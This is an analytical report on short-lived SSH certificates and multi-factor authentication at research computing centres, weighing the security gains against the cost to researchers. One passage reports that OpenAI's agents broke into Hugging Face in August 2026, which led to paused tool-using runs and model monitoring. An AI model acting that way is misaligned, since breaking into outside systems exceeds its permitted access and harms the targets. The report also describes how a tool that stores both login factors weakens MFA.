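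The team finished the work in less than six months, which it credits to having a small staff and few older systems to support. A laboratory with 300 researchers already at work would probably need longer. The evidence also comes from the first phase, which had 168 GPUs, about 3% of the full machine. The largest reported test involved 45 people using notebooks at a workshop. Most liked the system, except for some who knew only traditional clusters. An independent assessment against British government security requirements was still only planned. The paper calls the certificates short-lived but doesn't give their lifetime. It covers how people log in, but not how their jobs reach storage elsewhere.

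### Certificate lifetimes at computing centres

Other centres do publish their certificate lifetimes in their user documentation. *SSH client on macOS and Linux*, from the Finnish centre CSC, covers its new supercomputer, Roihu. *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)* comes from NERSC, a US Department of Energy centre in California, and CINECA's *Access to the Systems* covers Leonardo and other Italian supercomputers.

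| Centre | Certificate lifetime | How a user gets one | Required for SSH? | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC, Roihu | 24 hours | Signs an existing public key through a web portal or helper program | Yes | July 2026 |
| NERSC | 24 hours by default | Runs `sshproxy` and gives a password and one-time code, or uses a home institution's login | No | September 2026 |
| CINECA | 12 hours | Runs the `step` program and gives a password and one-time code in a browser | Yes | June 2025 |
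| Isambard-AI | "Short", with no figure | Runs a certificate program and logs in through a university | Yes | 2024 |

CINECA's example certificate, from 12 May 2025, was valid for only eight hours, so the lifetime may have changed or may vary. All the published lifetimes are far shorter than the month that Cambridge's mathematicians get. Karlsruhe's registered keys, which work only for a short time after a login with a second factor, are an alternative to daily certificates.

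These certificates let people log in, but a job that needs outside storage still needs its own credential. The clearest examples of jobs moving to short-lived credentials come from outside AI. Fermilab uses three-hour tokens for physics jobs, and SentinelOne uses one-hour credentials.

CSC made certificates compulsory on its new supercomputer, Roihu. Puhti and Mahti, the older machines it was shutting down in 2026, still accepted ordinary SSH keys. Users had to learn the new login when they moved their data to Roihu, but CSC didn't have to convert the old machines. Isambard-AI had a similar advantage.

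NERSC's certificates are optional, but its users can't rely on a permanent key instead. Anyone without a valid certificate has to type a password and a one-time code at each login, while those who use certificates do this once a day. The centre grants longer-lived keys for automated work only after a review. The certificate service is probably at least eight years old, because one example in the documentation dates from August 2018. Members of a team can also use it to enter a shared account, each with a personal password and code, so they don't have to share a key.

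#### Weaknesses that short lifetimes leave in place

At CSC, the user signs the same public key again each day, and Isambard-AI also signs a key that the user supplies. Someone with an old copy of the private key can therefore use it again if they also have a current certificate. NERSC's program avoids this by installing a new private key with each certificate.

Agent forwarding is another weakness, because an intruder on a login node can use it to sign with a connected researcher's key. NERSC's recommended settings turn it on for the centre's machines. CSC warns that forwarding to every server by default is insecure, but also explains how to use forwarding to copy data between supercomputers. A laboratory that adopts daily certificates should check whether the settings it recommends to users turn forwarding on.

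CINECA has introduced certificates for users but not for servers. Each cluster has several login nodes behind one address, so a user who reaches a different node from last time may see a warning that the server's identity has changed. CINECA tells users to delete the saved key and collect new ones with `ssh-keyscan`. That program accepts whatever key the server sends, so a user who ran it while connected to an impostor would save the impostor's key. Host certificates would remove the warning and the need for this workaround.

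The centres may also have to replace their keys because of the suspected weaknesses in elliptic-curve signatures. CINECA's example certificate uses P-256 and CSC recommends Ed25519, both of which are on the NSA's list of algorithms to look for. CSC also accepts RSA keys of 4,096 bits or more, so its users already have an alternative for their own keys.

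## What do expiring credentials cost researchers, and how can the cost be cut?

A researcher only has to set up a permanent SSH key once. If her laboratory switches to 12-hour certificates, she has to log in again every working day. Some of her editors and file-transfer programs may stop working, and her unattended scripts can't complete MFA prompts. Support staff get more requests for help. If the identity provider fails, nobody can get a new certificate.

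### Time spent logging in

Suppose each of the invented laboratory's 300 researchers gets a certificate twice a day, once in the morning and once for some work late in the evening. Each time, it takes 40 seconds to start the tool, enter a password, approve the login on a phone and wait for the result:

300 × 2 × 40 seconds = 24,000 seconds ≈ 6.7 hours a day

The laboratory loses most of one person's working day, every day, but each researcher loses only 80 seconds.

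The assumed 40 seconds is probably too high. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) measured logins to a Linux cluster at the University of California, Irvine, over nine months. The 2,559 participants, nearly all students, typed a password and then approved a request from Duo, a widely used MFA product, on their phones. The approval took 7.8 seconds on average, excluding the slowest 5%. Typing a username and a password that meets a strict policy takes about 10 seconds more, according to a calculation in *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014). That leaves about 22 of the 40 seconds for starting the tool and waiting.

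A daily certificate takes researchers more time than a permanent key but much less than MFA at every connection. If Anna opens 20 SSH connections a day and the cluster requires a password and a phone approval for each, she spends about six minutes a day on these steps. With a certificate, she completes them only once or twice a day.

### Interruptions and failed logins

Time spent at login prompts is the easiest burden to measure, but it may be the smallest. NIST studied the wider effects among its own staff in *Authentication Diary Study* (Steves, Chisnell and colleagues, 2014). It asked volunteers to record every time they had to prove their identity during one 24-hour period, including at doors and gates. NIST used the diaries of 23 people, most of them researchers, and interviewed 22 of them within a month.

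They recorded 528 events, or 23 each, with a range from 4 to 40. Something went wrong in 48 cases (9.1%), half of them mistyped passwords. At 10 seconds each, 23 logins take less than four minutes a day. Yet the interviews revealed much larger effects:

- Some people saved up tasks that needed the same system so that they had to log in only once, which delayed the tasks.
- Some put off work from home because a remote login needed a code from a separate device.
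- Some refused or returned work laptops, and colleagues then waited days for replies while they were travelling.
- Some logged in and then couldn't remember what they had meant to do.

Sasse and colleagues cite earlier research finding that switching tasks can reduce concentration for the next 20 to 30 minutes. Even if each of the laboratory's 600 daily logins took away only five minutes of a researcher's concentration, the total loss would be 50 hours a day, compared with 6.7 hours for the typing alone. Logging in before starting work probably disrupts almost nothing, but logging in while debugging could disrupt a lot, so it matters when certificates expire during the day as well as how often.

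The diary study is small and old, and its volunteers may have had strong feelings about passwords. Several had logged in less often than they expected, which suggests that people overestimate how often they log in. NIST's computers locked after 15 minutes without activity, and having to unlock them was among the main complaints. NIST's guidance for research clusters suggests replacing repeated cluster logins with a screen lock, but researchers may find unlocking their laptops just as irritating.

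Annoyed employees may also stop following the rules. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't comply with security policies. They concluded that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks to themselves, and are no longer willing to comply once the accumulated effort of security that doesn't help their main work reaches a limit, which the paper calls the compliance budget.

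The idea is plausible, but it can't predict whether a second daily login would exceed the limit, because the interviews didn't measure that limit. It does imply that all security chores count toward the same limit, so a laboratory that introduces a daily login could compensate by dropping another chore, such as the 90-day password changes that NIST's staff disliked.

A failed login can take much longer than a successful one. In the Irvine study, 4.35% of logins failed at the Duo step after the user had entered the right password, and 85% of those failures happened because nobody approved the request within a minute. At that rate, the laboratory's 600 daily logins would produce about 26 failures. Of 57 survey respondents, 25 had been unable to log in at least once, and 16 of those didn't have their phone with them. Prapty and Tsudik found no sign that people who called Duo annoying had spent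 longer on each approval, though the sample was too small to rule out a link.

Hastings, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying costs of enhanced security in multifactor authentication*, examined what people do after a failure. A university had changed its phone approval from a simple tap to typing a two-digit number shown on the login screen. They compared login records from before and after, covering mid-November to May in each academic year:

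| Measure, for logins with the phone app | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay at login | 3.5 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| Failed logins | 10.2% | 17.9% |
| Average time away per login event | 35 minutes | 81 minutes |

"Time away" is the gap between a failed login and the user's next attempt. The average can overstate lost work, because it includes the overnight hours when someone gives up at six in the evening and tries again the next morning. The change of method also can't explain the whole increase, since time away rose from 10 minutes to 24 for people who received codes by text message, whose procedure hadn't changed. Still, a laboratory that measured only the delay at login would have seen a difference of less than a second and missed the rise in failures.

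### Stopped jobs and lost mornings

A failed job can cost more than two weeks of logins. Suppose the laboratory's training job loses access to storage at 21:00 because nothing renewed its token, and nobody notices until 09:00. If each of the 512 containers has one GPU, the laboratory wastes 12 × 512 = 6,144 GPU-hours, or about $12,300 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. If an hour of a researcher's time costs $100, a day of logins costs $667, so the failure costs as much as about 18 days of logins. Making renewal inside jobs reliable is therefore a better use of an engineer's time than making the login page slightly faster.

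If the identity provider is down from 09:00 to 11:00, everyone whose certificate expired overnight cannot log in to the cluster. The laboratory could lose up to 600 hours of work, as much time as ordinary logins take over 90 days. The actual loss would be smaller, since researchers can read or write in the meantime, and running jobs and open SSH connections continue.

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

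It is impossible to tell how much of this burden came from credentials. Reducing standing privileges is the only measure on OpenAI's list that clearly concerns access rights. The others include isolating untrusted code, separating networks and monitoring models. OpenAI quantifies only the burden of monitoring, which uses computing power equal to about 20% of the model use being monitored. The statement is good evidence that strict security can delay AI research, but not that expiring credentials do.

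### Editors, transfers and agents that can't log in

Many programs use SSH in the background and were not designed to show a login prompt. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, has required a second login factor, through Duo, for SSH since August 2025. According to CSAIL's *SSH Access*, code editors such as VS Code and Cursor often have no good way to prompt for that factor. CSAIL users first connect by hand in a terminal, and the editor then shares that connection.

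AI coding agents have the same problem and tend to make it worse by retrying failed connections. Repeated failures cause CSAIL's systems to block the user's network address, so an agent can lock its user out while they are away. CSAIL advises users to connect before starting an agent and to tell it to stop and ask if a connection fails.

Expired certificates also cause confusing errors. According to NERSC, neither its server nor the user's SSH program reports that a certificate has expired, so the user just sees a request for her password and one-time code. A person can work out what has happened, but a script will hang or fail.

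Old keys can prevent a valid one from working. Many people load their keys into `ssh-agent`, a program that holds them in memory and offers them to servers one after another. In *SSHProxy*, a talk for NERSC's users, Singer (2019) warned that `ssh-agent` ignored certificate expiry dates. Most servers refuse further attempts after six, so a user with six expired keys in memory could get an "authentication failed" message before her SSH program offered today's key. NERSC's certificate tool now has an option that loads each key with an expiry time matching its certificate's.

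A long file transfer over an open connection will normally finish even if the certificate expires partway through, but a script that opens a new connection for each of 10,000 files will fail at the first file after the certificate expires. Anna can avoid this failure by renewing her certificate before she starts or by sending all the files over one connection.

### How NERSC introduced daily keys

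NERSC has described its change in more detail than most centres. Users previously made their own SSH keys, which never expired, and registered the public half with the centre. In January 2018 MFA was optional, and NERSC (2018) told users they could turn on one-time codes for SSH and easily turn them off again. The centre was still planning single sign-on and support for automated work.

By September, NERSC was preparing to make MFA compulsory. It explained in its slides that stolen credentials could enable further attacks, and that it was the only major computing facility in its Department of Energy programme that didn't yet require MFA. It also acknowledged users' fears in a slide titled "This is going to wreck my progres...", where it conceded that the existing way of logging in was extremely convenient and productive.

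The centre reduced repeated logins mainly through sshproxy, a service it built to issue its 24-hour certificates. Users needed only one MFA login a day for SSH, and the centre offered a similar arrangement for websites.

Twenty-four hours is too short for some automated work, so the centre also created what it calls scopes. Singer explains how they work:

1. A user asks for a longer-lived key, and staff review the request.
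2. If they approve it, they create a scope, which is a named setting with its own key lifetime (a week, for example) and a list of people who may use it.
3. The user adds the scope's name to her sshproxy command and gets a key with that lifetime. She can do this as often as she needs.
4. Her permission to use the scope itself expires, typically after a year.

A workflow with a one-week key needs a person's attention once a week instead of every day. A thief who copies the key can use it for up to a week but can't use it to get another one, because each new key requires a password and a one-time code. Because of the yearly expiry, somebody has to check again whether the workflow still needs special treatment.

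NERSC made MFA compulsory in most cases from 8 January 2019, the start of its new allocation year. Two months earlier, *NERSC Multi-Factor Authentication* (Singer, 2018) still listed support for notebooks and the centre's remote desktop as coming soon. NERSC's *User Actions Required for Allocation Year 2019* announced special office hours to help people set up their codes.

NERSC's user survey for 2018 was still running when MFA became compulsory, and NERSC lists the requirement among the themes in comments about what lowered satisfaction, alongside queue times and storage limits. The survey coincided with the switch, when MFA was most awkward for users, so it is weak evidence of how they felt a year later.

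The burden also varied with how people worked. Users could log in from one NERSC machine to another without entering another password, so those whose jobs started from inside the centre rarely saw a prompt. NERSC (2019) featured one such heavy user who found MFA little trouble, though a centre is likely to choose a satisfied user for its own news page.

In August 2019, Yang (2019) told users in *Using sshproxy* that the only practical difference from the old keys was having to get new ones every 24 hours. People who had always typed a password found logging in easier. Those whose software didn't support SSH keys were worse off, because they had to enter a password and code for every connection.

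Yang's slides also help explain a weakness in NERSC's recommended settings. Users with a permanent GitHub key wanted to use it from the supercomputer without a prompt, so Yang suggested agent forwarding, despite the risk from an intruder on the login node.

NERSC's 2019 paper, *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure*, calls the deployment a success. It says other centres had given talks about the technology, but nobody had discussed the harder problems, which were "largely social rather than technical". It also says sshproxy reduced the burden on users and staff and made MFA more suitable for scientific work. NERSC is judging its own project, but more than seven years later the default credential lifetime is still 24 hours, which suggests that users can tolerate it.

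The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) had introduced MFA earlier, in phases, on systems with more than 10,000 accounts (*Securing HPC*, 2017). Cost was an obstacle for TACC before users were. The centre had planned to use a product from Toopher, but another firm bought Toopher and the partnership ended (TACC, 2016). TACC then found four other suppliers too expensive and built its own system, partly from open-source components. A per-user fee that suits a laboratory with 300 people may be unaffordable for a public centre with thousands of occasional users.

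### A tool that stores both factors

Some people automate the daily login. A public program called sshproxy-rust fetches NERSC certificates without a prompt. According to *sshproxy-rust Documentation* (aryabhatt, 2024), the program is independent of NERSC, and the centre doesn't officially support it.

sshproxy-rust calculates the user's one-time codes for her. When a user sets up her phone, the phone and the server store the same secret. Every 30 seconds, each calculates a six-digit number from the secret and the current time, and a login succeeds if the numbers match. Anyone who has the secret can calculate the same codes without the phone. The user gives sshproxy-rust her password and this secret once, and the program keeps them in the operating system's credential store. Whenever she needs a certificate, it calculates the current code, sends it to NERSC with her password, and saves the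 new key and certificate. A timer could run the program every morning before she wakes up.

Some of the protection remains. A thief who copies only the certificate and its private key still loses access within 24 hours, and a thief who tricks her into revealing only her password can't log in. The operating system also encrypts the stored secrets, which is much safer than keeping them in a text file.

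But malware on Anna's laptop may be able to read both the password and the code secret, and the attacker can then get certificates on his own computer. Suppose the laptop has malware for a week before an administrator cleans it. If her one-time codes come from her phone, the malware can steal each day's certificate as she gets it, but the last stolen certificate stops working within a day of the clean-up. If the laptop held both static secrets, the attacker can keep getting new 24-hour certificates for months, until she changes the password or deletes the code secret from her NERSC account.

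NERSC already allows something similar. It lets people generate codes on their computers, and its list of suitable software includes password managers that store the password together with the secret that generates the codes. The main difference is that people normally have to unlock a password manager, whereas sshproxy-rust is built to supply both factors by itself.

A laboratory could prevent this by requiring hardware keys whose secrets no program can copy. But researchers who used such a tool for overnight transfers could no longer run them, and might turn to a worse workaround, such as leaving a connection open for weeks. A ban is more likely to succeed if the laboratory also offers an approved way to run automated work, like NERSC's scopes.

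### Lifetimes that fit the working day

The simplest way to reduce the number of logins is to choose a lifetime that rarely ends while people are working. Suppose Anna works from 09:00 to 18:00 and again from 22:00 to 23:00, and her 299 colleagues do the same. With 40 seconds per login, the cost for different lifetimes is:

| Certificate lifetime | Logins per person per day | Time for 300 researchers | Average time left for a thief |
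|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 33.3 hours | 30 minutes |
| 4 hours | 4 | 13.3 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 hours | 2 | 6.7 hours | 6 hours |
| 16 hours | 1 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 | 3.3 hours | 12 hours |

The last column assumes, as before, that the theft happens at a random moment in the certificate's life. Extending that life from 12 hours to 16 halves the number of times Anna logs in and gives a thief two more hours on average. Extending it to 24 gives the thief another four hours without reducing her logins any further. A 24-hour certificate can also expire while she is working. If she gets one at 09:10 on Monday and starts work at 09:00 on Tuesday, it runs out ten minutes later.

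The longer lifetime is better during an outage. If the identity provider fails at 08:30, everyone with a 16-hour certificate from the previous morning is already locked out, while people with 24-hour certificates can still open connections until 24 hours after they last renewed. The certificate tool can reduce this problem by letting people renew early, and it should warn them when their certificate is about to expire.

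### One login for many connections

CSAIL reduces prompts by letting several SSH sessions share one connection. On a Mac or Linux laptop, Anna could set this up for the laboratory's cluster with four lines:

```
Host *.lab.example
    ControlMaster auto
    ControlPath ~/.ssh/control-%C
    ControlPersist 30m
```

Her first connection needs a full login. Later sessions to the same machine, including those her editor opens, reuse that connection without another prompt. At CSAIL, the shared connection runs through a jump host, so one Duo approval covers every machine behind it. The shared connection closes once no session has used it for 30 minutes.

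Malware on the laptop can use the shared connection too. If Anna always has a terminal open, the 30-minute limit never takes effect, so a laboratory that allows sharing should also set a maximum duration on the jump host. Windows doesn't support the type of socket that connection sharing uses.

### Separate access for automated work

Computing centres deal with scripts that run unattended by giving automated work its own, narrower access.

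The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which supports the country's shared research clusters, provides special automation nodes that don't require a second factor. According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Automation in the context of multifactor authentication*, a user must first explain to the support team which commands she wants to run and with what software. She then uploads an SSH key to a central database with three restrictions in front of it. For the invented laboratory, the line might look like this, with the key shortened:

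```
restrict,from="192.0.2.*",command="/opt/wrappers/transfer_only" ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3Nza...
```

The word `restrict` turns off forwarding and interactive terminals. The `from` pattern limits the key to certain network addresses. It must include at least the first three of an address's four numbers, so it matches at most 256 addresses. The `command` setting works like the `force-command` option in a certificate. The alliance supplies ready-made programs that allow, for example, only file transfers or only Git or Slurm commands. The nodes ignore keys in `authorized_keys`, so an unrestricted key added there does not work.

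The key is still a static credential, and an attacker who takes over the computer that holds it can use it from a permitted address.

The command restriction can also be weaker than it looks. A user who may run Slurm's `sbatch` command can submit a job containing any program, and the job runs with all her permissions. Someone who may only transfer files might be able to overwrite a script that the account's owner runs later. The laboratory should therefore give each automated workflow a separate account that can read and write only the folders it needs. Someone who steals the key for the nightly copy then can't submit a job that reads the model weights.

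The Finnish centre CSC directs robot accounts away from SSH, mainly to a web interface based on FirecREST, through which a program can submit Slurm jobs, manage files and transfer data. The program sends a defined request for each action instead of opening a terminal session, which should make its activity easier to limit and record. However, researchers have to rewrite scripts that rely on SSH, and the program still needs a credential. If that credential is a permanent secret in a configuration file, the centre still has the problem of long-lived credentials.

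CSAIL makes exceptions for system accounts with limited permissions, which can log in with SSH keys after a security review. If the laboratory had 60 automated workflows and spent an hour a year reviewing each, the reviews would take one person about a week and a half. If reviews are slow, researchers have a reason to run their scripts under their personal accounts instead.

### Introducing the change in stages

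NERSC gave its users about a year to try MFA before requiring it, and TACC introduced it in phases. A gradual start lets staff find broken programs while only a few people depend on the new system. It also spreads out the requests for help. If one researcher in five needs 30 minutes of support, the laboratory's staff face 30 hours of work, which they can manage over a month but not in one morning.

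In the meantime, the old keys still work, so an attacker needs a key from only one person who hasn't switched. The people who put off the change longest may also be the ones with forgotten keys on several machines. The laboratory could start by switching the accounts that can read its most valuable model weights, and announce a date when the servers will stop accepting old keys from everyone else.

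Volunteers are a poor guide to how other researchers will cope with expiring credentials, because they are probably more comfortable with the technology and can go back to the old login method if something breaks. A better trial would include a whole research group, along with the code editors, shared accounts and overnight scripts it uses.

### Emergency access

People will lose their phones, so a centre needs another way to let them in. NERSC lets each user set up as many as four devices or programs to generate login codes, and print a list of single-use backup codes. Generating a new list cancels the unused codes on the old one, so a user who loses a list can limit the damage by replacing it.

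A user who has lost every device can set up a new one without help from staff by entering her username and password on NERSC's website and receiving a single-use code by email. But an attacker who has stolen her password and can read her email could do the same. For accounts that can reach valuable weights, the laboratory could require a video call with a colleague who knows the user.

An identity provider outage needs a different plan because it locks out everyone at once, including the administrators who might have to repair it. The laboratory could keep two hardware keys in a safe and configure the servers to accept them without a certificate. These would be static credentials with wide permissions, so every use should trigger an alert to several people. An administrator should test them every few months, since a server update could stop them from working without anyone noticing.

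The administrators could then sign certificates by hand for researchers with urgent work, after checking each person's identity another way. At five minutes per certificate, two administrators would need 12.5 hours to serve all 300 people. In a short outage, they would do better to help only the few who have a deadline or a failing job.
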